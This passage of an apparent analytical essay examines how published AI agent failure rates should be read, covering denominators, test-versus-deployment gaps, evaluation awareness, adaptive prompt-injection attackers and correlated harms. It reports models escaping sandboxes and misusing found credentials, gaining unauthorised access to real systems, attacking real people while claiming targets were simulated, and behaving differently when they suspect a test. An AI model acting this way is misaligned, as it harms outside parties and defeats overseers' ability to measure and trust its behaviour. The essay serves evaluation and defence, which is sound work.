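The scenarios may also not be fully independent. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another Anthropic test of the same kind. According to Faisal, its roughly 1,700 scenarios come from 26 sandboxes, or about 65 per sandbox. If only 5% of the variance were between sandboxes, the design effect would be 4.2, and the scenarios would be as informative as about 400 independent ones. If the scenarios behind Mythos 5.2's 3.1% rate were grouped in a similar way, its 95% interval would be about twice as wide as the 2.4% to 4.0% for 1,800 independent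 scenarios.

### Rates without a usable denominator

When a developer gives the counts behind a failure rate, a reader can at least calculate a confidence interval for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the counts for a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 11% to 35%, and it applies only to that exercise under those settings.

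A failure rate is harder to use when it is reported per completion rather than per run. Anthropic reports that one kind of unwanted action by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one model output, so a 50-step run contains about 50 of them. If 0.01% of completions are bad, the share of bad runs could be as low as 0.01%, if every completion in a bad run is bad, or as high as 0.5%, if each bad run contains only one. To calculate a confidence interval for that share, a reader needs the number of runs and the number of bad ones. Correlated actions within an episode don't count as extra trials, as Singh (2026) also points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

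Anthropic also reports that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. To calculate an upper bound on their rate, a reader needs to know how many runs were monitored and what share of such actions the monitor would catch. After a million independent runs with no detections, the bound is three in a million if the monitor catches everything and 300 in a million if it catches 1%.

A very large denominator can be just as misleading, because a useful one counts only the runs in which the harm could have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one incident in 47,000. After finding a fourth,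 it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million. The rate fell about 2,600-fold even though the number of known incidents rose, because the wider search included many transcripts from other kinds of work, most of which probably gave the model no chance to fail in this way.

A failure rate from repeated scenarios needs two denominators, the number of sessions and the number of scenarios. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives both for the model's behavioural audit, which ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. If a behaviour never appeared in the audit, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 0.13% if all sessions were independent and 0.26% if both sessions of a scenario always ended the same way. This disclosure is clearer than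 most that Kaur examined.

### When the test differs from deployment

Even a precise rate with a good denominator describes only the conditions of the test. The typical error of a test as an estimate of the deployed rate is

√(b² + V/n)

Here b is the difference between the true rate under test conditions and the true rate in deployment, V is the variance of one run, and n is the number of independent runs. More runs shrink V/n but do not change b.

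The Siren results suggest how large b can be. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave models routine work in weakened sandboxes and put something useful, such as a password or a file, just outside. Faisal reports that the newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. An accurate report could therefore put the newest models' failure rate below 1% or close to a third, depending on which event counts as a failure.

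The wording of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, also had a large effect. Some versions gave the model wide powers over the machine, or told it to search thoroughly and report everything it had looked at. Removing that text cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Naming the type of sandbox and adding six explicit rules made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. By comparison, a 30% rate measured on 1,700 independent scenarios has a sampling error of about 2 points either way. Testing ten times as many scenarios would reduce that error, but the rate would still be for a prompt that the shop may never use.

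These scenarios were designed to tempt the models, which ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. That may not be true for every deployment. For example, a shop that tells its agent to "do whatever it takes" to resolve a complaint might unintentionally recreate the temptation.

Safeguards can also differ between test and product in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company tested agents in coding and computer use without the additional safeguards it applies in production. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 shares an underlying model with the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers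 instead. So on some of the riskiest requests, a Fable customer is using a different model from the one whose failure rate they have read.

The model may also have changed since the test. METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot, as METR makes clear. Early testing is useful because the developer can still act on the results, but a buyer who wants to apply them to the released version needs a reason to think that later training didn't matter. The shop has the same problem with its own results. If its provider updates the model, the 3,000 clean runs apply to the old version, and 300 clean runs of the new one only bound its failure rate at about 1%, even if they are all independent.

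### Models that recognise a test

Even if a test copies the deployed prompt and tools exactly, the model may recognise that it is being tested. This distorts the measured failure rate only if it changes the model's behaviour.

To see why the behaviour matters more than the suspicion, let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, h₁ its harm rate in those runs and h₀ its harm rate in the others. The test measures

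s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₀

and deployment has the same formula with a different, probably smaller, s. If h₁ and h₀ are equal, suspicion makes no difference and the measured rate carries over. If the model does harm only when it suspects nothing, a test with s at 90% understates h₀ by a factor of 10.

Suppose the refund agent suspected a test in 90% of its 3,000 clean runs. Only 300 runs would then give direct evidence of its behaviour when it suspects nothing, and their upper bound is 1.0%, compared with 0.1% for all the runs together. (Both figures assume independent runs.)

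Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with access to the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far this awareness influenced the model's choices. The score reached the threshold, a link to a concrete choice or action, in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Awareness therefore seems to affect behavior in many of these runs, but cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, which a reader would need to correct the failure rate.

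A published failure rate may be too low or too high for deployment, because a model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. It may behave better if it thinks someone is watching. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models improved because of training or because they noticed the test. A model may also do more harm if it believes that nothing around it is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies AISI's incident, in which the model tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would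 harm real people.

For this reason Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a deployed agent can make the same mistake. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is in a simulation. Singh cites some evidence that this problem is limited, a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common in its own models than the company believes.

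Comparing the runs of an ordinary test in which the model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't isn't enough to show whether suspicion changes its behavior, because the tasks that arouse suspicion may also be the ones most likely to lead it to misbehave. Testers need to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same. The shop could run each refund task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User 7", and one with details copied from real orders. If common errors are equally frequent in both versions, that is some evidence that rare errors are too.

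### People who search for failures

An agent can fail much more often for thieves than for random customers. Suppose the refund agent overpays half the time when a customer uses a certain phrase, and 0.02% of customers happen to use it. Its harm rate is then one in 10,000, or about 100 overpayments in a month of one million ordinary runs. A thief who discovers the phrase and uses it 1,000 times can expect about 500 overpayments.

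The thief has changed P(x), the share of runs that each task makes up, but not f(x), the agent's probability of causing harm on each task. A bound from random tasks limits the average of f(x) over ordinary requests, but it barely limits f(x) on the worst task, which is the one a thief looks for.

Singh proves a stronger limit, for an attacker who can alter what an agent reads, such as the results of its tool calls. The attacker does nothing during the safety test, so everything the testers see has exactly the same distribution as it would without an attacker. No statistical test, however clever or long, can tell the two situations apart. Once the agent has passed, the attacker begins. If an unattacked agent passes with probability at least 1 − γ, and H uninspected runs follow, the expected number of extra harms is at least

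H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

where v is the harm rate under attack and p the rate without it. For 1,000 runs within the attacker's reach, a v of 50%, a p of 0.01% and a 90% chance of passing, that is about 450 harms.

The result doesn't contradict the test's error guarantee, which covers agents whose harm rate is high during testing. The result also assumes that the attacker knows when the agent has passed and keeps access afterwards, and that nobody inspects later runs or withdraws the approval. Knowing when the agent has passed is easy in practice, because a thief can wait until the shop's agent goes live.

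Singh tested the idea with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent on banking tasks from the AgentDojo prompt-injection benchmark. The agent passed its assessment in 48 trials, and Singh continued each of these twice from the same history, once with the attack on and once with it off. The agent broke a security rule on 96 of 192 tasks with the attack on and on none of 191 with it off (one more task timed out). The attack was present but inactive during the assessment, so a longer assessment of that inactive period wouldn't have helped.

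A second experiment withheld the pass date from the attacker, itself a language model. The attacker saw only a noisy signal that read "review" 80% of the time during assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the probability that the assessment was over at 7% before the pass and 74% after. It caused 2.07 violations per trial, compared with 1.41 when the signal was a coin toss. This difference is less certain than the first result because it is no longer statistically clear if trials with undefined outcomes are counted in the least favourable way.

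Continued monitoring does help if the monitor can stop the agent. In another 48 trials of 24 tasks each, a sequential monitor cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per trial, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its running total. Part of this reduction came from ending the work early, and the agent completed only about half the tasks. The monitor raised no alarm in 48 trials without an attack. Such a monitor doesn't prevent violations that occur before the alarm, so it is a poor defence against harms that the shop can't reverse.

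### Harms that arrive together

A published failure rate can be right on average and still understate how many failures occur in a bad month, because failures with a common cause tend to occur together. All four incidents Anthropic investigated happened in tests built by the same partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

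One agent's mistake could also spread to others. Suppose the shop lets its agents share notes on how they resolved past cases, and one agent records that it skipped the identity check and closed the case quickly. For simplicity, assume that each such incident causes exactly 50 runs to end in harm, including the first, before someone deletes the note, and that an average of two incidents start each month.

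| | Independent harms | Incidents of 50 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Average harms a month | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a month with no harm | Practically zero | 14% |
| Chance of 250 or more harms in a month | Practically zero | 5% |
| Variance of the monthly count divided by its mean | 1 | 50 |

After one month without failures, the shop might conclude that the agent had become safer. It could also run out of money for compensation in a month with many failures, even though such a month was bound to happen eventually.

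Testing agents one at a time would also get the average wrong. Isolated runs can reveal the two harms a month that start an incident but not the 98 that follow, so the measured rate would be two in a million instead of 100 in a million. To measure how harms spread between agents, testers have to run groups of agents with the same shared notes as in deployment and treat each group as one observation. A test with 20 separate groups of 100 agents has a sample size of 20, not 2,000, for estimating how often an outbreak starts.

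Agents that share no notes can still fail together. Copies of the refund agent use the same model, prompt and payment system, so one bad update could affect all of them on the same day. Once the shop has recorded enough harms, it can look for this by checking whether its daily harm counts vary more than they would by chance.

### What a report has to state

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviewed how transparent and verifiable the card is, without testing the models. A reader can check a failure rate in the same way, and recompute its bound, if the report states:

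- which event counts as a harm, and whether blocked attempts count
- the number of tasks, and the runs and harmful runs for each, as counts, including any runs that the testers dropped
- how the testers chose the tasks, and which ones share a template or environment
- the confidence level, the method, the planned number of runs and the rule for stopping
- how many known harmful and harmless runs the grader judged, and how many it got wrong
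- the versions of the model, scaffold and tools, with the system prompt and safeguards in force
- how often the model suspected a test, and what effect that had on its behaviour
- whether anyone searched for failures, and how many attempts they had
- whether the agents could influence each other.
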